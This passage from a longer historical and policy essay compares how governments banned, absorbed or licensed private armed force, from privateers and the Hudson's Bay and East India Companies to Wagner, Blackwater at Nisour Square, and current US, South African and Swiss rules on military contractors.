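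By the 1860s the Hudson's Bay Company could no longer defend its territory. The United States had come out of its Civil War with a large army and navy, and in 1866 Irish nationalists based there raided Canada. The Canadian province could not defend the territory either, and Britain did not want to pay to do so. The company had also long wanted to be rid of the Red River Colony, because administering the settlement reduced its fur profits.

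In 1869 the British colonial secretary negotiated terms under which the Hudson's Bay Company surrendered all its rights of government and its trade monopoly. In return it received £300,000 and a twentieth of the land opened for settlement, and it kept its trading posts and the land around them. Canada bought the territory with a loan that Britain guaranteed. The deed of surrender allowed the company to continue trading, and it stayed in business until 2025, in its later years as a chain of department stores.

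The separation worked because the fur trade did not need a government. Governing cost the Hudson's Bay Company money, so it was glad to give it up. In Bengal, by contrast, taxes were the main source of profit and the army secured them. The people of Red River had no part in the deal, and their exclusion delayed the transfer, as had happened with the East India Company's European soldiers. In late 1869 Métis settlers, who were of mixed Indigenous and European descent, formed a provisional government under Louis Riel. The transfer went ahead only in July 1870, after Canada agreed to make the settlement part of a new province, Manitoba.

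### Wagner

Unlike these companies, Russia's Wagner group turned its troops on its own government. Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman with close ties to the Kremlin, had built it up from 2014 into a force that fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. American officials estimated that it had about 50,000 fighters in Ukraine in late 2022, most of them convicts. Wagner had no charter, and private military companies were illegal under Russian law, but the state funded it anyway. President Vladimir Putin later said the state had spent 86 billion rubles, roughly $1 billion, on Wagner's wages and bonuses in the year to May 2023.

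On 10 June 2023 Russia's defense ministry ordered all "volunteer formations" in Ukraine to sign contracts with it by 1 July, which would have absorbed Wagner into the ministry's forces. Wagner's leader, Prigozhin, who had spent months accusing the ministry of withholding ammunition, refused the next day, and Putin then publicly backed the ministry. On the night of 23 June Wagner fighters crossed into Russia. They occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, sent a column toward Moscow and shot down several military aircraft, killing their crews. The column turned back within a day, about 200 kilometers from the capital by Prigozhin's account, after the president of Belarus brokered a deal. Prigozhin had other grievances, including an alleged Russian strike on a Wagner camp, but he said afterwards that the aim had been to prevent Wagner's destruction.

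Putin then gave the fighters a choice, which the original order had not done. They could sign with the ministry, go home or move to Belarus. In July the ministry announced that Wagner had handed over more than 2,000 pieces of equipment. Prigozhin and his military commander, Dmitry Utkin, died in a plane crash on 23 August. Some Wagner fighters joined the National Guard or Chechen units. In Africa, the defense ministry's new Africa Corps took over much of Wagner's work and many of its men, and it replaced Wagner in Mali in 2025. In the Central African Republic, Wagner kept operating under its own name after Prigozhin's death.

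The state got most of what it had wanted in June, but provoked a mutiny in the process. Splitting the force also prevented any single successor from commanding all of it.

### Absorbing a holder that can resist

Marcuzzi and Terzi argue for acting early. They say governments left the chartered companies alone because rival powers had companies too, and stepped in only when the damage had become hard to ignore. By then the companies' arrangements were deeply entrenched. The loan of 1773, which followed a financial collapse, and the transfer of 1858, which followed a revolt, both fit this account well. Virginia also supports the argument, because it was absorbed early and met little resistance.

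But to act early, a government must know which company will become dangerous and want what it would be taking over. In 1700 the East India Company was a trading business with a few guarded warehouses. By the time its power was obvious, the chance to act early had passed, and the ministry that tried to take control of the Company through the India Bill of 1783 was dismissed.

The gradual method worked in Britain because of conditions that were missing in Russia. The East India Company's directors and shareholders lived in London, within reach of the courts, and they needed a new charter every twenty years. At each renewal the state could take one concession and leave them enough to make agreement worthwhile. Wagner had no charter to amend and no shareholders to buy out. Its leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, stood to lose his whole position on a fixed date, while thousands of armed men still took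 his orders. The defence ministry already controlled much of Wagner's money and ammunition, but it demanded command of the force before it had weakened Prigozhin's authority over the commanders.

The Company's directors might well have been unable to lead an armed revolt even if they had wanted one. In 1809 more than 90 percent of the white officers in the Company's southern territories mutinied and tried to overthrow its governor there. Although the directors held the legal rights, the officers had the means to resist. A government dealing with such a company has to win over or replace those who operate the dangerous capability, as well as those who own it.

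Taking over gradually also had drawbacks. By 1845 the Company's army was about two and a half times as large as it had been in 1782, and for most of that period the Board of Control could direct how the Company used it. The Board's authority made the final transfer easier, but it did not prevent the conquests or the revolt of 1857.

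## How states license military contractors

Governments with much firmer control of their forces had also been hiring armed companies for decades before Wagner mutinied. In March 2013 the US Defense Department had 65,700 troops and 108,000 contractors in Afghanistan. Most of the contractors did unarmed support work, but Tabarrok and Nowrasteh count 18,000 in private security.

### Why armed companies came back

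The United States hired guards for Iraq and Afghanistan because it was short of people, whereas the rulers who relied on privateers had been short of money. Western armies had shrunk after the Cold War, and the two long occupations needed guards for convoys, bases and officials. A company could recruit them for one contract and dismiss them afterwards. It could also hire foreigners, most of whom the US military may not enlist. According to a House committee report quoted by Tabarrok and Nowrasteh, the Soviet army in Afghanistan had used a substantial part of its force to guard its supply lines, while the Americans left nearly all of that risk to contractors.

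Naval patrols off Somalia pushed pirates outward over some 2.5 million square miles, more than the warships could cover, so shipowners brought armed guards back to sea. By 2012–13, at least half the merchant ships crossing the Gulf of Aden carried armed protection, according to E-International Relations. Britain, Greece and Germany let companies supply it, while the Netherlands, Denmark and Italy preferred to put military personnel aboard. The Dutch and Danish governments later allowed companies too when their defense resources ran short, and Italy did so after its marines accidentally killed two Indian fishermen and set off a dispute with India. E-International Relations attributes the differences to national political culture, which may explain each country's initial policy but not why they all came to accept companies.

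Governments have mostly kept combat for their own forces. American procurement rules reserve "inherently governmental" work for public officials. This includes combat and the command of troops, and guidance issued in 2011 added guard duty that is likely to turn into combat. Since 2009 Congress has also barred contractors from interrogating the military's prisoners, unless the defense secretary grants a waiver. A contractor may therefore use a machine gun to defend a convoy but not to attack a village, though guards on a road where insurgents attack most convoys will still fight often.

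### The American controls

The United States regulates military contractors through several controls run by different offices, rather than through a single license. Which controls apply to a company depends on the customers it chooses.

| Step | Who can refuse | What officials check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | State Department | Owners, directors, foreign control, criminal record | Fines or prison for selling without it |
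| Export license | State Department, and Congress for large sales | The service, the client and the effect on foreign policy | Up to 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation, civil fines, loss of export rights |
| Government contract | The agency that is hiring | Past performance, vetting, training, certification | Withheld payment, termination, exclusion from federal contracts |
| Rules on force | The military commander, or the ambassador for embassy guards | Each guard's background and weapons training | Loss of permission to carry a weapon, removal from the country |
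| Reporting | Nobody, since it is a duty and not a permission | Shots fired, deaths, injuries, damage | Lost fees or termination |
| Criminal law | Prosecutors, who can decline a case | Whether a statute covers the guard, and the evidence | Prison |

The first two steps rest on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976 and its regulations. Registration lasts a year and doesn't by itself authorize any work. The company then needs State Department approval for each agreement to train foreign forces or help them use weapons, and the department can revoke that approval later. The department can also reverse a refusal. In 1998 it turned down a request from MPRI, a Virginia company run by retired generals, to advise the government of Equatorial Guinea, which had a very poor human rights record. After MPRI lobbied officials and members of Congress, the department let the work go ahead.

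These export rules fit military training better than ordinary guarding. A company that protects a mine or a warehouse for a private client abroad may need a license only for its guns and armor.

When the US government is the customer, the contract matters more than the export license. Defense Department contracts for armed guards abroad require the company to follow PSC.1, an American management standard, or its international counterpart, ISO 18788. Both require background checks, training records and a complaints procedure. The military does not require a bond like the ones privateers posted, though Tabarrok and Nowrasteh think it should consider one. Contractors also collect their fees without a hearing like those held in prize courts.

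Guards may shoot to defend themselves and the people or property covered by their contract. The company must report every shot, but oversight depends on officials reading the reports. As contract values rose sharply in Iraq and Afghanistan, the number of Defense Department staff monitoring these companies fell by a quarter. In 2010 each government auditor was responsible for more than $2 billion of private military contracts.

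Criminal law is the least certain of the controls. The Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 lets federal prosecutors charge Defense Department contractors with serious crimes committed abroad. In 2004 Congress extended it to other agencies' contractors, but only if their work supports the Defense Department's mission. In 2006 Congress also put contractors who accompany the armed forces in military operations under military law, but commanders have hardly ever used it against them.

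### Nisour Square

Blackwater, a North Carolina company, guarded American diplomats in Iraq for the State Department. On 16 September 2007 one of its convoys drove into Nisour Square, a crowded traffic circle in Baghdad, and guards fired machine guns and grenades into the traffic. Iraqi investigators counted 17 dead civilians, and American prosecutors brought charges over 14 deaths. The guards said insurgents had shot at them first, but the jury rejected that defense.

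The State Department had plenty of warning about Blackwater. Staff of a House committee found that the company's guards had been involved in 195 shootings in Iraq since the start of 2005 and had fired first in more than 80 percent of them, although their contract allowed only defensive force. On Christmas Eve 2006, a drunken off-duty guard killed a bodyguard of Iraq's vice president. The company flew him home within two days, with the department's agreement, and no court tried him. The department received the required reports but did little with them.

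Two gaps in jurisdiction protected the guards at Nisour Square. A 2004 order by the American-led occupation authority exempted foreign contractors from Iraqi courts for acts connected with their contracts, and it remained in force after the occupation ended. In American law, the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act of 2000 covered State Department guards only if protecting diplomats supported the military's mission. In 2017, ten years after the shootings, an appeals court ruled that it did.

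The duty to report also hindered the prosecution. State Department investigators had required the guards to make statements about the shootings, promising that nobody would use the statements against them in a criminal case. At the end of 2009 a judge dismissed all the charges because prosecutors had relied on those statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and the trial opened in 2014. Thirty witnesses traveled from Iraq to Washington to testify.

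One guard, Jeremy Ridgeway, pleaded guilty and testified against the others. The jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder, and Paul Slough, Evan Liberty and Dustin Heard of manslaughter and a firearms offense. The appeals court overturned Slatten's conviction in 2017 because he should have been tried separately. His second trial ended without a verdict. At his third, in 2018, he was again convicted of murder, and he was later sentenced to life in prison. The other three first received 30 years each, which a judge reduced to between 12 and 15 after the appeal. President Donald Trump pardoned all four men on 22 December 2020. The UN's expert group on mercenaries said the pardons violated US obligations under international law.

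The pardons alone don't expose a flaw in how the United States licenses contractors, because a president can pardon any federal crime. But the president who pardoned these guards headed the government that had hired them under contract to protect American officials. He could not have pardoned them for convictions under Iraqi law, though an Iraqi prosecution might have had other weaknesses.

### Case-by-case approval in South Africa

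South Africa forbids military work for foreigners unless the government approves it. Parliament passed the Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act in 1998, after Executive Outcomes, a company staffed by veterans of the apartheid-era army, fought for the governments of Angola and Sierra Leone. The act bans mercenary activity outright, at home or abroad, and defines it as "direct participation as a combatant in armed conflict for private gain".

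For other military assistance, the *Regulation of Foreign Military Assistance Act, 1998* (acts.co.za, 1998) requires a company to obtain authorization before it offers the service and then approval of the agreement itself. The National Conventional Arms Control Committee, a group of ministers that also oversees arms exports, examines each application. Its criteria include human rights and the risk of making a regional conflict worse. The penalty for going ahead without permission is a fine, prison or both.

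South Africa's system is stricter on paper than the American one, because the government can stop each job whoever the client is. But it works only on those who apply, and many of the South Africans who took guard jobs in Iraq never did. Courts have also been lenient. In 2005 Mark Thatcher, son of the former British prime minister, admitted a part in financing a helicopter for a failed coup in Equatorial Guinea. He paid a fine of 3 million rand and avoided prison. Bosch (2018) describes attempts to strip South Africans of their citizenship for taking security jobs abroad.

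The ban is also awkwardly worded. *Regulating Foreign Military Involvement*, published by ICoCA, the body that oversees the industry's code of conduct, notes that mercenaries have no right to be combatants under an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The definition therefore rests on a status that mercenaries can't lawfully hold. Parliament passed a broader replacement in 2006, but it has never taken effect. According to an official reply to a parliamentary question, reproduced by Politicsweb, this was because the government had not finished the regulations.

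The 1998 act therefore still governs new cases. *Private Military and Security Companies Challenge South Africa's Regulatory Bodies*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, discusses one in which police discovered in 2024 that a group of Libyans were being trained at a South African security company. In November 2025 the government began investigating how 17 South African men came to fight in the war in Ukraine.

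### Prior declaration in Switzerland

Under a law in force since 2015, a Swiss company must declare a planned security service abroad before starting it, rather than formally apply for a license. According to Lawbrary's *Art. 1 Complex environment*, the declaration must include the weapons, the place, the number of people, the duration and the special risks. Officials have 14 days to check it, according to FDFA's *Federal Act on Private Security Services Provided Abroad (PSSA)*, a guide from the Swiss foreign ministry. If they see a possible conflict with the law's aims, such as Swiss neutrality or respect for human rights, they open a review and consult the economic and defense ministries. If the review confirms the conflict, they must prohibit the activity.

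The company must wait for the state's decision, and the state can refuse. In practice this is a licensing requirement, although most applicants complete the process in two weeks.

Switzerland's *Federal Act of 27 September 2013 on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (droit-bilingue.ch, 2013) bans taking a direct part in hostilities outright. Nobody may recruit, train or supply people for that purpose from Switzerland, or control a company from Switzerland that does so. The ban therefore covers a parent company based there even if its fighters never enter the country. The maximum sentence is three years, according to BHR Law's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad (PSSA)*, and the authorities can dissolve the company.

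The ministry publishes figures every year, which is unusual in this field. Twenty-one companies made 82 declarations in 2025, according to the FDFA's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of the Federal Act* (2026). Officials opened one review, prohibited nothing and filed two criminal complaints, one of them over possible direct participation in hostilities. They have opened one review a year since 2023, down from 26 in 2019 and three in 2020.

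The fall could mean that companies have learned what the ministry will accept. The government also narrowed the law. In June 2019 the ministry ordered Pilatus, a Swiss aircraft maker, to stop supporting the Saudi and Emirati armed forces, and from January 2021 new rules exempted some services of this kind. But most of the fall came in 2020, so the new rules can't be the main cause. The figures cover only activities that somebody reported or officials discovered.

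### Montreux, the industry code and the UN talks

Unlike the American, South African and Swiss laws, the Montreux Document, which states adopted in September 2008, is not binding. It restates existing legal duties for three kinds of state: the one that hires a company, the one where the company works and the one where it is based. Its second part contains more than 70 recommended practices, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies (PMSCs)*. The ICRC, the Red Cross committee that helped develop the document, reports that 61 states and three international organizations support it. A state that ignores the recommendations does not breach a commitment, though it may still violate the treaties that the document restates.

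The companies have a parallel text, the International Code of Conduct of 2010. Members accept limits on the use of force, vet their staff and let an association in Geneva, ICoCA, monitor them. Governments, companies and civil society groups share control of ICoCA. For certification, independent auditors check a company against a standard such as PSC.1 or ISO 18788, and ICoCA adds its own human rights assessment. ICoCA can suspend or expel a member, but a company that leaves can stay in business.

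Customers can make the code compulsory in practice. Swiss embassies in dangerous places may hire only ICoCA members, and the US State Department has made membership a condition of its main contracts for embassy guards. ICoCA (2025) reports that company membership has grown by nearly 18 percent a year since 2022, and these requirements may help to explain why. Companies whose clients don't care about the code have much less reason to join. Mosidze (2025), in *Weapons, Private Military and Security Companies, and International Law*, adds that neither Montreux nor the code has effective enforcement, and that both treat companies mainly as recipients of weapons, although some now supply them.

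National laws leave gaps too. A UN expert group that studied 60 countries found more gaps than good practices, according to Scoop's *Calls for new international standards on private military* (2017). The same year, the UN Human Rights Council set up a working group of states to write an international framework for military contractors, without deciding whether it would be binding. The framework's fifth draft would require states to control how contractors acquire and move weapons, and to prevent them from obtaining any weapon that international law prohibits. Several delegations wanted to delete a list of examples that included cyber weapons and weapons of mass destruction.

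The states met again in Geneva on 27–30 April 2026. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told them that the world needed an effective framework, in a speech listed in Isenberg's *High Commissioner Türk* (2026). Privacy International objected in *PI's recommendations to amend draft instrument on private military and security companies* that the revised draft said too little about surveillance, by then a large part of the business. Some governments instead feared conflicts with their own laws and unnecessary burdens on companies operating lawfully, according to *How can the international community hold private military and security companies accountable?* (2026) by DCAF, a Geneva center that advises on the oversight of security forces. In July 2026, after nine years of work, the states still had not agreed on a text. The group's mandate ran only to October, as Global Survivors Fund's *Towards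 an international legal framework* (2025) notes.

### Depending on the company

Supporters of licensing can point to changes made after Nisour Square. The State Department put its own agents and video cameras in Blackwater's convoys. Congress ordered common rules on training, weapons and incident reporting for armed contractors in war zones. American embassy guards have not committed a shooting on that scale since, although the wars also wound down and there were fewer guards. Victims have also had some success in civil courts. In November 2024 an American jury ordered the contractor CACI to pay $42 million to three Iraqis over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison two decades earlier, and CACI appealed.

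Tabarrok and Nowrasteh believe that better contracts could fix many of the remaining problems, but their own example from Afghanistan shows how hard such contracts are to write. The US military paid trucking companies to supply its bases. Many of them delivered the supplies, as their contracts required, by paying insurgents not to attack, which helped finance the enemy.

Critics make a more basic objection, that a government can't credibly threaten to revoke a license when its own work depends on the holder. In 2007 the State Department had roughly 1,450 security agents worldwide, while Blackwater alone had more than 800 people in Iraq. After the Nisour Square shootings the embassy stopped its staff from traveling by road, but within days Blackwater was escorting them again. The department renewed the company's Baghdad contract in April 2008, while the FBI was still investigating. Patrick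 Kennedy, the department's head of management, explained why that May: "If the contractors were removed, we would have to leave Iraq."

Iraq ended the arrangement in January 2009 by refusing Blackwater an operating license. The State Department then gave the Baghdad work to a competitor, Triple Canopy, and many of Blackwater's guards went to work for the new contractor. The department could replace the company, but it still needed largely the same people. In 2010 Blackwater, by then called Xe, agreed to pay $42 million over hundreds of alleged export violations and remained free to bid for federal contracts.

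Dependence can also deepen because the companies recruit from the forces that would have to replace them. In 2005 the Pentagon began offering special forces soldiers up to $150,000 to reenlist. Doug Brooks, who led an industry association, argued that contract work mainly attracted soldiers who were about to retire, and so increased the number of people available. He may have been right about the total, but the government can call on a retired soldier on a company's payroll only as long as it keeps paying the company.

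Oversight is weak in a different way when contractors have no government client, as in Gaza in 2025. From May, armed guards from UG Solutions, an American company, protected food distribution sites there for the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private body with American and Israeli backing. In July two contractors told the Associated Press that colleagues had used live ammunition and stun grenades as hungry Palestinians scrambled for food. The firm managing the sites said that guards had fired only away from civilians. No federal agency had hired the guards, so the American rules on contracts and reporting did not apply to them, and the act of 2000 very probably didn't either. The foundation had also registered in Geneva, and TRIAL International, a Swiss legal group, asked the authorities there whether it should have declared its use of armed guards. The Swiss regulator of foundations began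 to dissolve the Geneva entity that July, but for failings such as the lack of a valid Swiss address.

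## Which conditions favored each route

The United States kept hiring armed guards after Nisour Square because it had too few of its own, whereas Britain had the world's strongest navy when it gave up privateers. Contrasts like this suggest that a government's circumstances strongly influenced which route it took, but scholars disagree about which circumstances mattered.

Thomson found that states got rid of private armed force in an "ad hoc, piecemeal fashion", using different methods for different practices. They ended privateering by treaty and used domestic laws to restrain citizens from fighting for foreign rulers. The trading companies went bankrupt, merged, lost their charters or gave up their governing powers, but no agreement ever forbade them. Governments dealt with pirates through warships, trials and pardons.

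Thomson then asks why the methods differed so much. The relative power of states can't explain the difference. Britain objected to both privateering and the recruitment of mercenaries but sought an international ban only on privateering. Most other countries followed an American law on mercenaries that the United States passed when it was weak.

### Trouble with other states

Thomson argues that governments acted when private force drew them into disputes with other governments. For centuries rulers had shared the proceeds of private violence while denying responsibility for it. That became harder when other rulers began to hold them to account for attacks launched from their territory.

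In the early eighteenth century, English pirates in the Indian Ocean were robbing the Mughal emperor's ships. Because the pirates spoke English, he suspected the East India Company of working with them and demanded that it protect his shipping. Once the Company began escorting his ships, the pirates attacked its ships too, and it turned to the Royal Navy. To suppress the piracy, Britain sent warships, but it also had to strengthen the courts in its American colonies, replace corrupt officials and close the markets where the pirates sold their loot.

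The American law on mercenaries began with a similar complaint. In 1793 the French minister to the United States recruited Americans in Charleston as privateers against British shipping. Britain protested, and the secretary of state, Thomas Jefferson, accepted that the United States owed compensation for three captured ships. The Neutrality Act of 1794 then made it a crime, on American soil, to accept a foreign commission, enlist for a foreign state or organize an attack on a friendly country. By 1938, 49 countries had lasting laws of this kind.

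A state could also have to pay for damage it was blamed for. After the American Civil War, the British government, not the shipbuilders, paid for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other British-built Confederate raiders. The Center for Maritime Strategy, an American naval policy think tank, cites this as a warning to people who want Congress to commission privateers again.

Thomson's last chapter offers a general explanation for the timing. By about 1800, states had dropped most of their claims to own stretches of sea, which left open who was responsible for violence there. The American and French revolutions had also made citizens the source of the state's authority, so it was harder for a government to disown what its citizens did abroad. Thomson points out that the new rules came mainly from states with strong legal traditions, such as the United States, Switzerland and Britain, and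 not from France, Spain or Prussia. France only partly fits this pattern, because a French minister formally proposed the Declaration of Paris and France ended the corsairs of Algiers by invading in 1830.

The last chapter explains the differing methods only through separate accounts of each practice. Ending privateering took a bargain because Britain wanted every naval power to stop and could offer to give up its own claims over neutral trade in return. The East India Company lost its claim to sovereignty when European powers were settling who owned what in Asia, and the Hudson's Bay Company lost its governing powers when Britain needed a stronger barrier to American expansion. These accounts are plausible, but a government couldn't use them to predict which method would come next.

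Thomson's thesis fits piracy and mercenaries very well, but other practices less well. In 1856 Britain worried less about answering for its own privateers than about what other countries' privateers would do to its merchant ships. Diplomacy explains why the Company lost legal title in 1813 better than it explains why the Company lost its army in 1858, after a revolt in India. The thesis also understates the role of domestic opponents, since by Thomson's own account rival merchants and other critics helped end the Company's trading monopoly.

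Thomson also believed, in 1994, that once state control over private force began to grow, it could only keep growing. The armed companies in Iraq are hard to reconcile with this. A defender could reply that Washington still decided what the guards were for and left only the weapons and staff in private hands. But Thomson classified privateering in the same way, as a state's decision carried out with privately owned force.

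### Trade, navies and the cost of ruling

Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, argues that Thomson pays too much attention to legal authority and too little to the economy. Seventeenth-century governments mostly followed mercantilism, which treated world trade as fixed, so that one country could increase its share only at another's expense. On that view, capturing a rival's cargo was a sensible way to get richer. Merchants armed their ships because nobody else would protect them. Mabee therefore sees privateers and even pirates as part of the state's power rather than a challenge to it. They lost their usefulness as trade became more profitable than plunder and as navies took over protecting merchants, who paid for it in taxes.

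Most of this evidence comes from 1650 to 1750, so it can explain why private raiders became less useful but not why governments abolished privateering a century later. Mabee's own account also complicates the role of navies. France had one of Europe's largest battle fleets in the early 1690s, and when the fleet achieved little, the king lent royal warships to privateers.

Hillmann and Gathmann found that the number of British privateers equaled 41 percent of the merchant fleet in the war of 1702–13 but 9 percent by the Napoleonic Wars. At constant prices, the expected revenue from one commission fell from £4,924 in the Seven Years' War to £237 in the Napoleonic Wars. These amounts are rough because the figures for individual prizes are incomplete. Hillmann and Gathmann estimate that better opportunities in trade and poorer returns from raiding together explain more than 60 percent of the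 decline in privateering.

That estimate combines two different causes. Britain's growing trade gave shipowners a better alternative to raiding, and that was likely to last. Raiding also brought poorer returns, partly because British privateers had less to capture. In 1797 France exported only 36 percent as much as before its revolution, mainly because its colonial trade had collapsed. A recovery in French trade would have made raiding more attractive again.

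*Company-states and the creation of the global international system* (Phillips and Sharman, 2020) explains the fall of the chartered companies in a similar way. The companies did well while distance sheltered them from European wars and governments lacked the means to rule overseas. From the mid-eighteenth century, the wars spread to Asia and armies became more expensive. For most of that century, the Dutch East India Company spent more on administering its territory than it earned from trade. Meanwhile, governments were learning to run distant possessions themselves, with salaried officials recruited by examination.

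As with the ban on privateers, these slow changes explain why Britain could take on the government of India, but the Indian revolt explains why it did so in August 1858.

### Eight conditions

These accounts, together with the history of the contractors, suggest eight conditions that might push a government toward one route or another.

The first condition is whether the state can provide the service itself. If it can, it gives up little by banning private holders. A government that has no substitute, and will still want the service after the private holders stop, would lose it under a ban, so it has to take over the holders or license them.

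Absorption is easier when there are few holders and they have assets that keep their value under a new owner, such as forts, ships or the right to collect taxes. If hundreds of small firms share the business, or if its value lies mostly in employees who can resign, the state may pay for a takeover and get little. Holders who can earn a comparable living another way will probably resist a ban or a partial takeover less.

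Other governments can push a state to act by blaming it for what its private holders do. They can also make action safer by agreeing to the same rule, because a state that disarms alone may end up weaker than its rivals.

An activity is observable if officials can find out with reasonable effort who is doing it and how. Every route requires some observability, but licensing requires the most. An inspector enforcing a ban on armed guards only has to find one, while an inspector enforcing a license has to find out whether a guard fired in self-defense. *The Rise, Fall, and Rise Again of Privateers*, an article first published in The Independent Review, links the end of American privateering to this problem, because the federal government had made privateers' performance hard to monitor. The bounties of 1813 may be an example, since a privateer who burned an enemy ship had no prize to show a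 court.

The last condition is a crisis, an event that makes the existing arrangement impossible to defend or pay for. A crisis gives a government the support it needs to act, whichever route it prefers.

The table compares the ban on privateers that the European powers signed in 1856, the British Crown's takeover of the East India Company in 1858, and the American licensing of armed contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan. "Thin" marks a cell with little evidence. "Disputed" means historians disagree or the evidence is mixed.

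| Condition | Prohibition: privateers | Absorption: East India Company | Licensing: American contractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| State substitute | Yes. Britain and France had the two strongest navies | Disputed. The Crown had troops of its own but held India largely with the Company's | No. The State Department had about 1,450 security agents worldwide, and Blackwater alone had over 800 people in Iraq |
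| Continuing need | Low. Britain and France commissioned no privateers in the Crimean War | High. Britain could not disband the army and keep its territory | High. An official said that without contractors "we would have to leave Iraq" |
| Few holders, transferable assets | No. Britain issued about 25,000 commissions between 1689 and 1815 | Yes. One company held the army, the land and the treaties | No. Many firms competed, and guards moved between them |
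| Blame from other states | Disputed. Neutrals had long protested, but Britain mainly feared foreign privateers | Disputed. It mattered to the legal title by 1814, much less to the transfer of 1858 | Yes. Iraq refused Blackwater an operating license in 2009 |
| Rivals accept the same rule | Yes. Seven powers signed together, though Britain's reasons are disputed | Thin. The Dutch state had taken over its own company in the 1790s, but no common rule existed | Thin. Sixty-one states support the Montreux Document, which does not bind them |
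| Observable activity | Yes. A privateer had to bring prizes before a court | Thin. London could direct the Company from 1784 but did not prevent its conquests | Poor. In 2010 each auditor was responsible for over $2 billion of contracts |
| Profitable alternatives | Yes. British shipowners were already moving into trade | Partly. Shareholders kept their dividend, but the Company had no trade left | Thin. Some firms also guard ships, mines and warehouses |
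| Crisis | The Crimean War exposed a clash between British and French rules | The revolt of 1857 | The Nisour Square shootings of 2007 brought tighter rules, not a ban |

The entry on Britain's reasons for signing needs the mark because Lemnitzer's and Clarendon's accounts are still rival explanations. *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'* starts from the complaint that nobody had convincingly explained why Britain signed.

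All three routes involved some form of blame and some form of crisis. These help explain why governments acted, which is where Thomson's account is strongest, but not which route they chose. How much each government needed the private force better distinguishes the cases. Britain could do without privateers but not without the Company's army, and the United States could not run its embassy in Baghdad without guards.

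The number of holders helps to distinguish the Company from the contractors, but it only partly explains why the United States left its guards in private hands. The government could have put them on the public payroll, but it preferred contracts because it expected the occupations to end. Rulers had used privateers in much the same way, commissioning them for a war and letting the commissions lapse afterwards. A need that comes and goes seems to favor licensing, whereas the Crown expected to govern India indefinitely.

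### Cases outside the table

The American refusal to join the 1856 ban on privateering is the easiest test case. The United States needed privateers, had no navy to replace them, and the ban came with no equal limit on warships, so its refusal was to be expected.

The same conditions wrongly predict that the United States would accept the new rules in 1907. It no longer needed privateers, but it still refused over the principle that Crawford describes, the safety of private property at sea. The table does not include principles among its conditions. It also does not distinguish between signing a ban and obeying one, and the United States had been obeying the ban on privateering for decades.

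The table's conditions favored absorption for the Hudson's Bay Company. A single company held territory and governing rights that could be transferred, and Britain still needed somebody to govern the land and keep it from the United States. The company could still profit from the fur trade, which suggests it would give up its territory and governing rights willingly, and that is roughly what happened in 1869 and 1870. In 1741 a company official had fired across the bows of two Royal Navy ships that had come to spend the winter at his fort, but by the 1860s the company no longer wanted to govern.

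Two of the rows fit this case badly, however. The company faced no sudden crisis. Canada also took over the territory without the means to defend it, so the lack of a substitute did not prevent the transfer.

Wagner also looks like a candidate for absorption. Russia was at war and needed the fighters, who belonged to one organization under one leader, and much of their equipment was easy to hand over. The defense ministry tried to absorb them. The row on profitable alternatives gives some reason to expect that Prigozhin would be unhappy, since the ministry's order offered him nothing to replace the position he would lose, but not that he would mutiny and send an armed column toward Moscow.

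A fourth case goes against the table. In the 1880s European governments again chartered companies to rule colonies in Africa, Southeast Asia and the Pacific, in some cases copying the old charters word for word. They wanted private investors to pay for expansion, even though they now had armies and colonial officials and should have had little use for company rule. According to Phillips and Sharman, the German companies in Africa and New Guinea and the British East Africa Company soon failed, and governments took over their territories. Others, such as the British South Africa Company, survived longer at a loss. So a state may license a private company to save money, even when it could do the work itself, and then have to absorb the company's role if it fails.

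### Limits of the comparison

None of these is a clean test. The conditions were chosen after the outcomes were known, which makes it easy to find ones that fit. With eight conditions and only three cases, several quite different explanations would fit equally well. For example, the table would still account for all three cases without the row on profitable alternatives.

The cases also influenced one another. Britain decided two of them within 28 months, with many of the same politicians in Parliament. Thomson says that a truly comparative method is impossible here, because the disappearance of private violence was a single historical change and its forms were not fully independent. That is a good reason to tell the story as a narrative and not to treat the table as a set of separate experiments.

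The two older precedents began as licensing, and their commissions and charters gave governments something they could later withhold. Someone studying privateering in 1750 would have called it a stable licensing system. American contractors may likewise be at an early stage of a sequence that ends in a ban or a takeover.

The table also leaves out the most common response, which was to do nothing. Thomson was struck by how reluctant states were to act. Critics urged the British government to control the trading companies almost from the time they were founded, but the government took about two centuries to claim sovereignty over the East India Company's lands. Russia funded Wagner for years without licensing it or enforcing the law against it. A proper comparison would include many such periods of inaction to see whether the eight conditions were absent from them, though in several they were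 probably present.

Mabee raises a deeper difficulty, which is that all eight conditions assume the state and the private holder are separate. In the seventeenth century, kings treated their states as family property and merchants sat among the politicians who regulated them, so the two were often not separate. The objection is strongest for the early companies. It is much weaker for 1856 or 2007, when everyone involved could distinguish navies from shipowners and embassies from their contractors.

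### Choosing a route and making it work

Need, a substitute, foreign blame and a crisis mainly affected what governments decided, while other conditions mainly affected what happened afterwards. A government can choose badly even when all four are present, because none of them makes people obey.

The United States outlawed filibusters in 1794. These were private military expeditions that set out from the country to seize foreign territory, mostly Spanish or Latin American. Foreign protests had given the government a strong reason to forbid them, but they continued until about 1860. Local officials helped the organizers, juries refused to convict them, and William Walker ruled Nicaragua for eighteen months. The expeditions ended after the Civil War had strengthened the federal government and the abolition of slavery had removed one of the main motives for seizing land to the south. Free land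 and railroad building also gave settlers and investors other opportunities at home.

At this later stage, success depended most on whether the state could see violations and whether potential violators had profitable alternatives. The ban on privateers was easy to monitor because prizes needed ports and courts, and British shipowners had little reason to break it because trade paid better. Piracy was harder to suppress. When the Royal Navy patrolled the Indian Ocean, the pirates moved to the Bahamas, and when Britain restored order there, some went back to Madagascar. Britain made lasting progress only by combining patrols with honest courts, fewer buyers for stolen goods and terms on which pirates could return to ordinary life.

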